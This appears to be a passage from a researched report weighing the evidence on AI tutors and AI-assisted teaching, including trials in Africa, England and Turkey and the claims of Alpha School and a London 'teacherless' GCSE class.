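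Google is making the tool easier to use without the package. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026) announced in November that Guided Learning is coming to Google Search and to Google Classroom, the company's software for managing classes. A pupil who opens it from a search page at home has no partner, no lesson aim and no class discussion afterwards, so the result from Sierra Leone is weak evidence about what that pupil will learn.

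### Extra lessons in Nigeria and Ghana

In 2025, the World Bank had already reported gains from teacher-led AI sessions in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students from nine public schools in Benin City could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks. Teachers guided them in computer labs as they used a general chatbot based on GPT-4 for activities that followed the curriculum. About half the eligible students expressed interest, and the researchers randomly chose participants from that group.

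Students who received a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who did not. The effect on the whole test was 0.31 SD, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students without a place had less chance to learn. Students who attended more sessions gained more, though they may also have been more motivated.

The English gain in Nigeria is close to the mathematics gain in Sierra Leone, but it is weaker evidence of the AI's effect. The Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone mostly replaced ordinary mathematics lessons, whereas the Nigerian sessions gave students up to 18 extra hours of English that the comparison students didn't get. The same hours with the same teachers and a good textbook might have produced much of the gain, and the trial can't show how much.

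An earlier trial in Ghana has the same problem. Pupils used Rori, a mathematics chatbot on WhatsApp, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, in addition to their usual mathematics lessons. They gained about 0.37 SD more than pupils who had only the lessons. This suggests that a cheap chatbot can make extra practice worthwhile where schools have few other resources, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is better than other uses of the same hour.

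### When AI writes the teacher's material

If much of the benefit comes from how teachers plan and lead lessons, it matters whether they do the planning themselves. Whittaker's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* reports on a trial in England with 259 secondary teachers. Those who used ChatGPT with a guide to using it well spent 31 percent less time planning, a saving of about 25 minutes a week. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research in November 2026, say the trial detected no decline in the quality of lesson plans. But a lesson plan of the same quality doesn't guarantee that pupils learn as much.

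*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial in Turkey that measured the effect on pupils of giving their teachers an AI assistant. The researchers randomly gave some teachers in a chain of private schools the assistant for their own work, while the rest taught as usual. It ran on GPT-4o and followed the national curriculum. The trial lasted ten weeks in spring 2025 and included 193 teachers and about 2,800 middle and high school pupils.

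Pupils whose teachers had the assistant reported 0.11 SD less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the subject for its own sake. They found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. The drop was larger where teachers had used AI heavily before the trial.

When teachers used AI in the trial, their pupils' average exam results did not change. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, only pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse, by 0.129 SD in exams and 0.183 SD in confidence. Outside examiners set the exams, so differences in teachers' marking can't explain the lower results. The claim that pupils learned less when their teachers used AI is therefore true only of pupils with lower-performing teachers.

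Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their pupils' earlier marks. Those marks also depend on the pupils, so a good teacher with a weak class could count as lower-performing. The harm may therefore have fallen on weaker pupils, whoever taught them. Kirschner, a critic of AI in schools, also mentions that many pupils scored near the maximum on the exams (a ceiling effect). Such exams can fail to measure changes among strong pupils, which may explain some of the contrast between stronger and weaker teachers.

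Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of offering this particular assistant. If AI use was harmful, a comparison with teachers who used no AI might have shown a larger loss.

### Why might the pupils have lost interest?

In about two thirds of their conversations with the assistant, the teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Few conversations were about pupils' misconceptions or how to adapt work for different pupils. The typical conversation contained only two messages from the teacher, which Sungu and colleagues interpret as a sign that teachers mostly accepted what the assistant gave them.

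Sungu told Barshay that AI-written material may lack the teacher's personal voice, and that stronger teachers may treat it as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers could also have edited the text outside the chat, where the researchers would not have seen it.

The result for weaker teachers seems to conflict with the trial of Tutor CoPilot, in which AI suggestions helped the pupils of less experienced tutors most. Walker and colleagues suggest that differences in what the tools produce, and in the expertise needed to judge it, may explain the contrast. A tutor can check a short suggested reply against the pupil's last message. Judging a complete set of lecture notes means imagining how a whole class will respond, which is harder for a teacher who doesn't know the topic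 well.

AI may also help more where teachers have less knowledge or fewer materials. In Sierra Leone, 13 teachers said they used Gemini to prepare lessons, and 12 said they had learned from it. One had always told pupils to "put a zero" and now knew to call it a placeholder. Another had relied on textbooks borrowed from friends. Gemini gave these teachers knowledge and materials they had lacked. The Turkish teachers worked in private schools and probably had good materials already, so the assistant was more likely to replace their own work. This is speculation, since the two trials differed in many other ways and the Sierra Leone trial did not test the effect of AI on lesson preparation.

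The Turkish trial is relevant to the advice to give AI tutors teacher-curated material, although it did not involve an AI tutor for pupils. That advice assumes that the teacher can supply information the model lacks. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to list common mistakes with brackets and pastes the list into the tutor's instructions. The list will probably include multiplying only the first term, but a capable tutor already has that information. The instructions are now longer but still contain nothing about the class.

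A useful note would record that most of this class made the mistake on Tuesday, and what helped them see it. AI could help the teacher write this down, or find the pattern in photographs of pupils' work, but the information has to come from the class. The teachers in Port Loko got it by walking from table to table while pupils worked, and could use it in the discussion a few minutes later.

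## Has any school put AI in the teacher's place?

A few schools have stopped employing people to teach academic subjects. The largest is Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that started with one campus in Austin, Texas, in 2014 and planned to have about 50 by autumn 2026. The best-known British example is a GCSE class at David Game College, a private college in London. Both seem to have more adults per pupil than an ordinary state school, although journalists have called them teacherless.

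### A day at Alpha School

*What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes a day at Alpha that starts just before nine with a group activity. Pupils then work on laptops for four half-hour sessions, in mathematics, science, social studies and language, and spend another 20 minutes on skills such as taking tests. Alpha advertises this as two hours of learning, though with breaks it fills most of the morning. Workshops on subjects such as personal finance and public speaking take up the afternoon.

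The most detailed account of the morning comes from a parent whose three children attended Alpha's school for gifted pupils in 2024–25, and who reviewed it for the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025). Each child usually had 8 to 12 lessons to finish in a day. A typical lesson was a video followed by problems, and the program marked each answer at once and explained any mistake. When a pupil kept struggling, the program prompted her to book a video call with a remote teacher, usually in Brazil. The parent's daughter had a call more than once a week. She waited five minutes for one call and two days for another.

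Pupils also earned tokens worth ten cents each, up to about $2 a day, which they could spend on toys and snacks. They earned nothing for a lesson unless they got at least 80 percent of it right. The parent had tried the main practice program at home the summer before, and every session was a fight. Once the children were earning tokens alongside their classmates, they asked to do extra lessons at the park.

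Alpha calls the adults in the room guides. They motivate pupils and run the workshops, and need a degree in any subject but no teaching qualification. Jennifer Gabler, whose children have done well at the Brownsville campus, told CNN that a guide may point a stuck pupil towards a YouTube video but is not allowed to teach. She would still like someone who knows the material to step in when needed. Alpha says it also has qualified specialists for reading, handwriting and pupils who learn differently, so some human teaching remains, much of it by video call.

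Most Alpha campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* The Brownsville campus, in a poor part of Texas, charged $10,000, but half its pupils had a parent at the rocket company SpaceX, according to a 2024 Alpha video. The school also chooses its pupils. Jacobs, in *Alpha reality check*, cites the education writer Dan Meyer, who reads the admission rules as excluding children whom another school has suspended or expelled for their behaviour. MacKenzie Price, Alpha's co-founder, has said pupils must be "coachable".

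### Is the software an AI tutor?

Alpha's lessons mostly did not use AI to teach in 2024–25, and the parent found no generative AI in them. Pupils did most of their mathematics, science and language on IXL, a practice program that many ordinary schools use. Some of the comparison classes in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo used it too. Alpha had added a common login, a record of each pupil's progress and a schedule for reviewing old topics.

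Alpha replaced much of this in 2025–26 with TimeBack, a platform that uses generative AI far more widely. Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, told Scientific American that he trains AI models to teach and to deal with children's misconceptions. But Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher who saw the mathematics program in 2025, thought it resembled established adaptive software such as IXL.

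The change allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, by a mathematics teacher at a public school in Colorado, averages the growth figures that Alpha released for the first half of 2025–26 and gets about 2.5 times the usual rate in mathematics and 2.8 in reading. Before the new platform, Alpha had been claiming 2.6. The teacher concludes that the technology makes little difference and that motivation explains the results. Joe Liemandt, the billionaire who finances the school and serves as its principal, nearly agrees, and Alpha School quotes him on its website as saying, "Ten percent technology. Ninety percent motivation." Half a year with new and unreliable software is a short test, and the pupils had changed too, since the school was growing fast. Still, the figures give no sign that language models have sped up learning at Alpha.

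### Do pupils learn 2.6 times as fast?

The figure comes from Alpha's own analysis of MAP, the test that the Tennessee trial also used. MAP's norms predict how much pupils in a given grade with a given starting score will gain by the spring. The multiple is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain.

Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) makes it possible to check the claim for one year. It covers about 150 pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade. Averaged over all of them, the results for 2024–25 were:

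mathematics: 19.6 points gained ÷ 11.6 points predicted ≈ 1.7

reading: 14.6 points gained ÷ 9.4 points predicted ≈ 1.55

No grade reached 2.6 in either subject. Alpha may have used different pupils, a different year or a different method. Averaging the multiples of individual pupils, for example, can produce a much higher number, because older pupils normally gain very little. The norms predicted a gain of 2.7 points in reading for Alpha's eighth graders, so one who gained 7 points would have a multiple of 2.6. A kindergartner who beat the prediction by the same 4.3 points would have a multiple of only 1.3.

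Even 1.7 is a high figure, and at least 65 percent of pupils in every grade beat their individual predictions in both subjects. Rich children's tendency to score well doesn't explain this, because the predictions already allow for each child's starting score, as a parent pointed out in a comment on the teacher's article. The parent's daughter began the year at the 97th percentile, where a typical child gains 7 points by winter, and she gained 17.

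Selection could still explain part of it. As in the Goblins study, pupils with the same starting score can differ in how hard they work. Alpha's pupils had to be willing to take feedback to get a place, and their parents sought out an unusual school, so they would probably gain more than average at almost any school. The report also counts only pupils who took both tests, so it leaves out any who left during the year because the method didn't suit them. Alpha's pupils also practise taking tests, which could raise their scores.

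Andrew McEachin, who helped to develop MAP, told Scientific American that the results may reflect who attends the school, and that nobody can use such reports to credit a particular programme. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, would compare Alpha with other expensive private schools, most of which don't publish their growth. For comparison, the Colorado teacher's own pupils, in a school that charges no fees and uses ordinary whole-class teaching, had just achieved 1.5 times the predicted growth.

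According to Astral Codex Ten, children in the home version of the program used the same software for about two hours a day and progressed at roughly the normal rate. That is respectable for two hours a day, but the school's adults, rewards and classmates seem to account for most of what makes Alpha different.

Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told CNN that Alpha won't let independent researchers evaluate its claims. Alpha replied that outside critics don't know its approach and that it employs its own researchers.

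### Results on state tests

Alpha has also tried its method on pupils it did not select. In autumn 2025 it opened Unbound Academy, a free online charter school in Arizona for grades 4 to 8 that accepts every eligible applicant. Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run. In Austin, Alpha supplied its program to an existing charter, Texas Preparatory School, which was already at risk of closure because of low scores and failed audits. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, compared Alpha's statements with the state test results.

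| School and measure | Alpha's figure | State test |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound, proficient in English | 65% (forecast) | 28% |
| Unbound, proficient in mathematics | 60% (forecast) | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory, passing | 50–60% (claimed result) | 21%, up from 19% |

At Texas Preparatory, the share of pupils working at grade level fell from 10 percent to zero. Unbound's preliminary first-year scores were below the 34 and 40 percent that Alpha had expected its pupils to start with.

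Neither school gave the method a fair trial. Unbound is entirely online, so it has no guide sitting next to the pupils, and online schools tend to do badly whatever software they use. Texas told Texas Preparatory midway through the partnership that the school would have to close. But these are the only results for which outsiders set the test and published or checked the scores, and they don't resemble the ones in Alpha's publicity.

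Regulators have mostly rejected Alpha's applications to open charter schools. By March 2026 it had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved one. Pennsylvania's education department called the teaching model "untested". The Texas State Board of Education voted 10 to 3 against it in summer 2025, citing screen time, the use of AI to teach and doubts about the test gains.

Public money has reached Alpha anyway. Texas now pays part of some private-school pupils' fees through vouchers, and most of Alpha's more than 30 campuses in the state qualify. The voucher office checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives an annual standardised test, but it doesn't check whether pupils learn. Churchill (2026), in *How Texas Helped a Private School Chain’s AI Tool*, reports that the state's education commissioner and his staff also helped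 bring the software into public schools, and that at least three districts now use it. Trials in ordinary schools could finally provide a proper comparison if the districts choose at random which classes use the software and let outsiders analyse the results.

### The London class

David Game College started its Sabrewing programme in September 2024. In *The Concept*, the college promised that adaptive platforms would teach all the core GCSE subjects and that pupils would have no teachers. Chung's *UK School trials teacherless Classrooms* reports a maximum of 20 pupils in a group and three learning coaches, one of them a former Latin teacher. If all three work with one full group, there is one coach for about every seven pupils.

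Daily Sabah's *UK's teacherless AI classroom* describes the coaches as qualified teachers, unlike Alpha's guides, but they need not know the subjects. They help pupils use the software and teach skills such as debating. The software reports on how each pupil is studying, and the college's descriptions suggest that it also selects material and adjusts the pace. That doesn't require a language model, so the class is weak evidence about AI tutors even if it succeeds.

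The course costs more than £27,000 a year, TechRound reports, which is above the average for a private school. David Game College's *Revolutionary AI-powered GCSE Programme* recommends it to pupils who are retaking their exams and don't want to sit through topics they already know. These pupils have already had ordinary teaching at least once. It is much easier for software to teach someone who has studied the whole syllabus and has a few gaps to fill than a 14-year-old who is new to chemistry.

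David Game College's *Revolutionising Education* now describes Sabrewing differently, as a one-year GCSE and A-level course that combines the software with individual coaching and "small class teaching". The college doesn't seem to have published exam results for the class, so outsiders can't tell whether pupils did better than they would have on an ordinary retake course.

### What the adults still do

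Both schools moved explanations and marking to software and kept adults for much of the rest. Gerald LeTendre, who researches education policy at Pennsylvania State University, accepts the basic idea behind Alpha but told Scientific American that good tutoring differs from good teaching. He knows of no evidence that AI tutoring alone can produce everything pupils get from a classroom, most of which an algebra test would not measure.

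Alpha takes motivation more seriously than any other part of its model, but its efforts to motivate students can go wrong. At a meeting in 2023, several Brownsville parents said that their children were staying up late or logging extra hours to raise their figures, sometimes in tears. Jessica Lopez withdrew two daughters who had met their targets on paper, then found when they moved to a public school that they had fallen behind. Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety and says that Brownsville has since changed completely. Reports from a few families don't establish how common such problems are, but someone has to watch for them, because a program that rewards completed lessons would have recorded these children as successes.

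Safeguarding also needs a person. Alpha's software can record a pupil's face and track her eyes, and it alerts parents if she rushed her questions. It may well detect sooner than a teacher would that she has stopped reading. But it can't determine whether she is bored, ill or frightened of going home, so somebody has to find out and act.

Marking is harder to hand over to AI in some subjects than in others. A program can reliably mark an answer such as x = 6, but essays are harder to judge because they may be fluent and still miss the question. A teacher who knows the pupil may also recognise that she didn't write the essay. The parent who admired Alpha's mathematics thought its first writing program was poor, and believed the school was already redesigning it. Greg Kestin, who led the Harvard physics trial, worries about what he calls "brittle knowledge". Pupils who learn and take tests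 under similar conditions may do well on those tests but be unable to use what they know anywhere else.

Reich told CNN that the school experiences people value most are "more orchestral than individual". A discussion of a novel, for example, needs several people who have read the same book, which is difficult to arrange when each child is on a different lesson. At Alpha, pupils work together in afternoon workshops led by the guides. This may be a good solution, but MAP doesn't test what happens in the workshops, and an ordinary school could run the same ones if it had as many adults.

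### Where would the savings come from?

An adult's cost per pupil is simply the adult's pay divided by the number of pupils:

| Arrangement | Pay | Pupils per adult | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, full guide | $100,000 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Alpha, associate guide | $60,000 | 5 | $12,000 |
| Alpha's charter-school ratio, same pay | $60,000 | 20 | $3,000 |
| Ordinary class, same pay | $60,000 | 25 | $2,400 |

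The first two rows use the pay and ratios that Astral Codex Ten gives for 2024–25. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that guides now earn at least $100,000. The last two rows apply an associate guide's pay to larger groups, to show the effect of the ratio alone. The figures exclude pensions, buildings and specialist staff.

The technology costs little by comparison. If a school pays $15 a year per pupil for a licence, the price of Khanmigo, and buys each pupil a $300 laptop that lasts three years, it spends $115 per pupil a year. An ordinary school could recover that by adding one or two pupils to each class of 25. According to the account that the Colorado teacher quotes, TimeBack cost Alpha more than $100 million to develop, but a company can spread that cost over all the pupils it attracts.

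So a school saves a substantial amount only if it employs fewer adults or pays them less. With 40 pupils per adult instead of 25, the cost in the last row would fall to $1,500, a saving of $785 per pupil after paying for the technology. Hiring someone at $40,000 to watch a class of 25 would save $685 per pupil. Alpha's private schools have done neither and have five times as many adults per pupil as the ordinary class in the table. Its charter schools planned to have far fewer. That is the version a state could afford, but its results so far have been poor.

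Larger groups would also make the supervisor's job harder. The helpers in the reading trials had little success even with groups of two to five, and a supervisor with 40 pupils and no knowledge of the subject would have less to offer each of them. Daniel Kebede, a British union leader, wants any move towards AI teaching to come with extra money for equipment. A school that paid for the equipment out of its existing budget would have to cut something else.

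### Where there is no teacher to replace

Comparisons with a good teacher are irrelevant to a child who doesn't have one. Hendrick argues that the quality of teaching varies more within a single school than the public would ever tolerate among doctors or dentists, and that "you can't scale good teaching", whereas a company can improve software for every class at once. Julie Pickren, who voted for Alpha's charter as a member of the Texas board, hoped it would help districts where pupils are struggling.

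Hendrick works for Alpha, but software does spread more easily than skill. Its faults spread with it, though, and Scientific American cites an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site, that found faulty lessons in Alpha's program. Pickren was hoping to help schools like Texas Preparatory, but the results from Tennessee and from the reading trials suggest that the pupils she has in mind are often the least likely to use software by themselves.

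The case for using AI as additional help is stronger than the case for using it to replace a missing teacher. A pupil whose family can't pay for a tutor, and whose school can't find one, loses nothing if she gets half an hour of AI practice on top of her lessons. In a trial in Ghana, using the Rori chatbot this way produced a large gain. None of the trials described here compared AI-led lessons with the cover lessons a school would otherwise provide when a teacher is missing.

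The London class suggests one way to try it. A school that can't recruit a physics teacher could put a qualified teacher of another subject in charge of the room and let an AI tutor teach the physics. The pupils would still have an adult who can run a class, notice trouble and speak to parents, but not one who can tell when the AI's explanation is wrong. The school would therefore still need a physicist, perhaps shared with other schools, to choose the material and check samples of the pupils' conversations with the AI.

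England's government has taken a more cautious approach. It plans to offer disadvantaged pupils AI tutoring tools, which its chosen companies are still helping to develop. Its product standards are written for schools where teachers and other staff receive the tools' reports and alerts. Ministers had earlier described AI mainly as a way to help with lesson planning and marking.

US Education Secretary Linda McMahon has held up Alpha as an example of where schools should be heading. Arthur Steinberg, who leads a teachers' union in Pennsylvania, opposed Alpha's application there because he objects to any district using AI to replace teachers. Kelly Miller, Kestin's co-author on the Harvard trial, thinks Alpha's approach is better than what most American schools now offer, but wants a more rigorous analysis of why it works before anyone expands it. She also doubts the point of a school where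 pupils have no relationship with a teacher.
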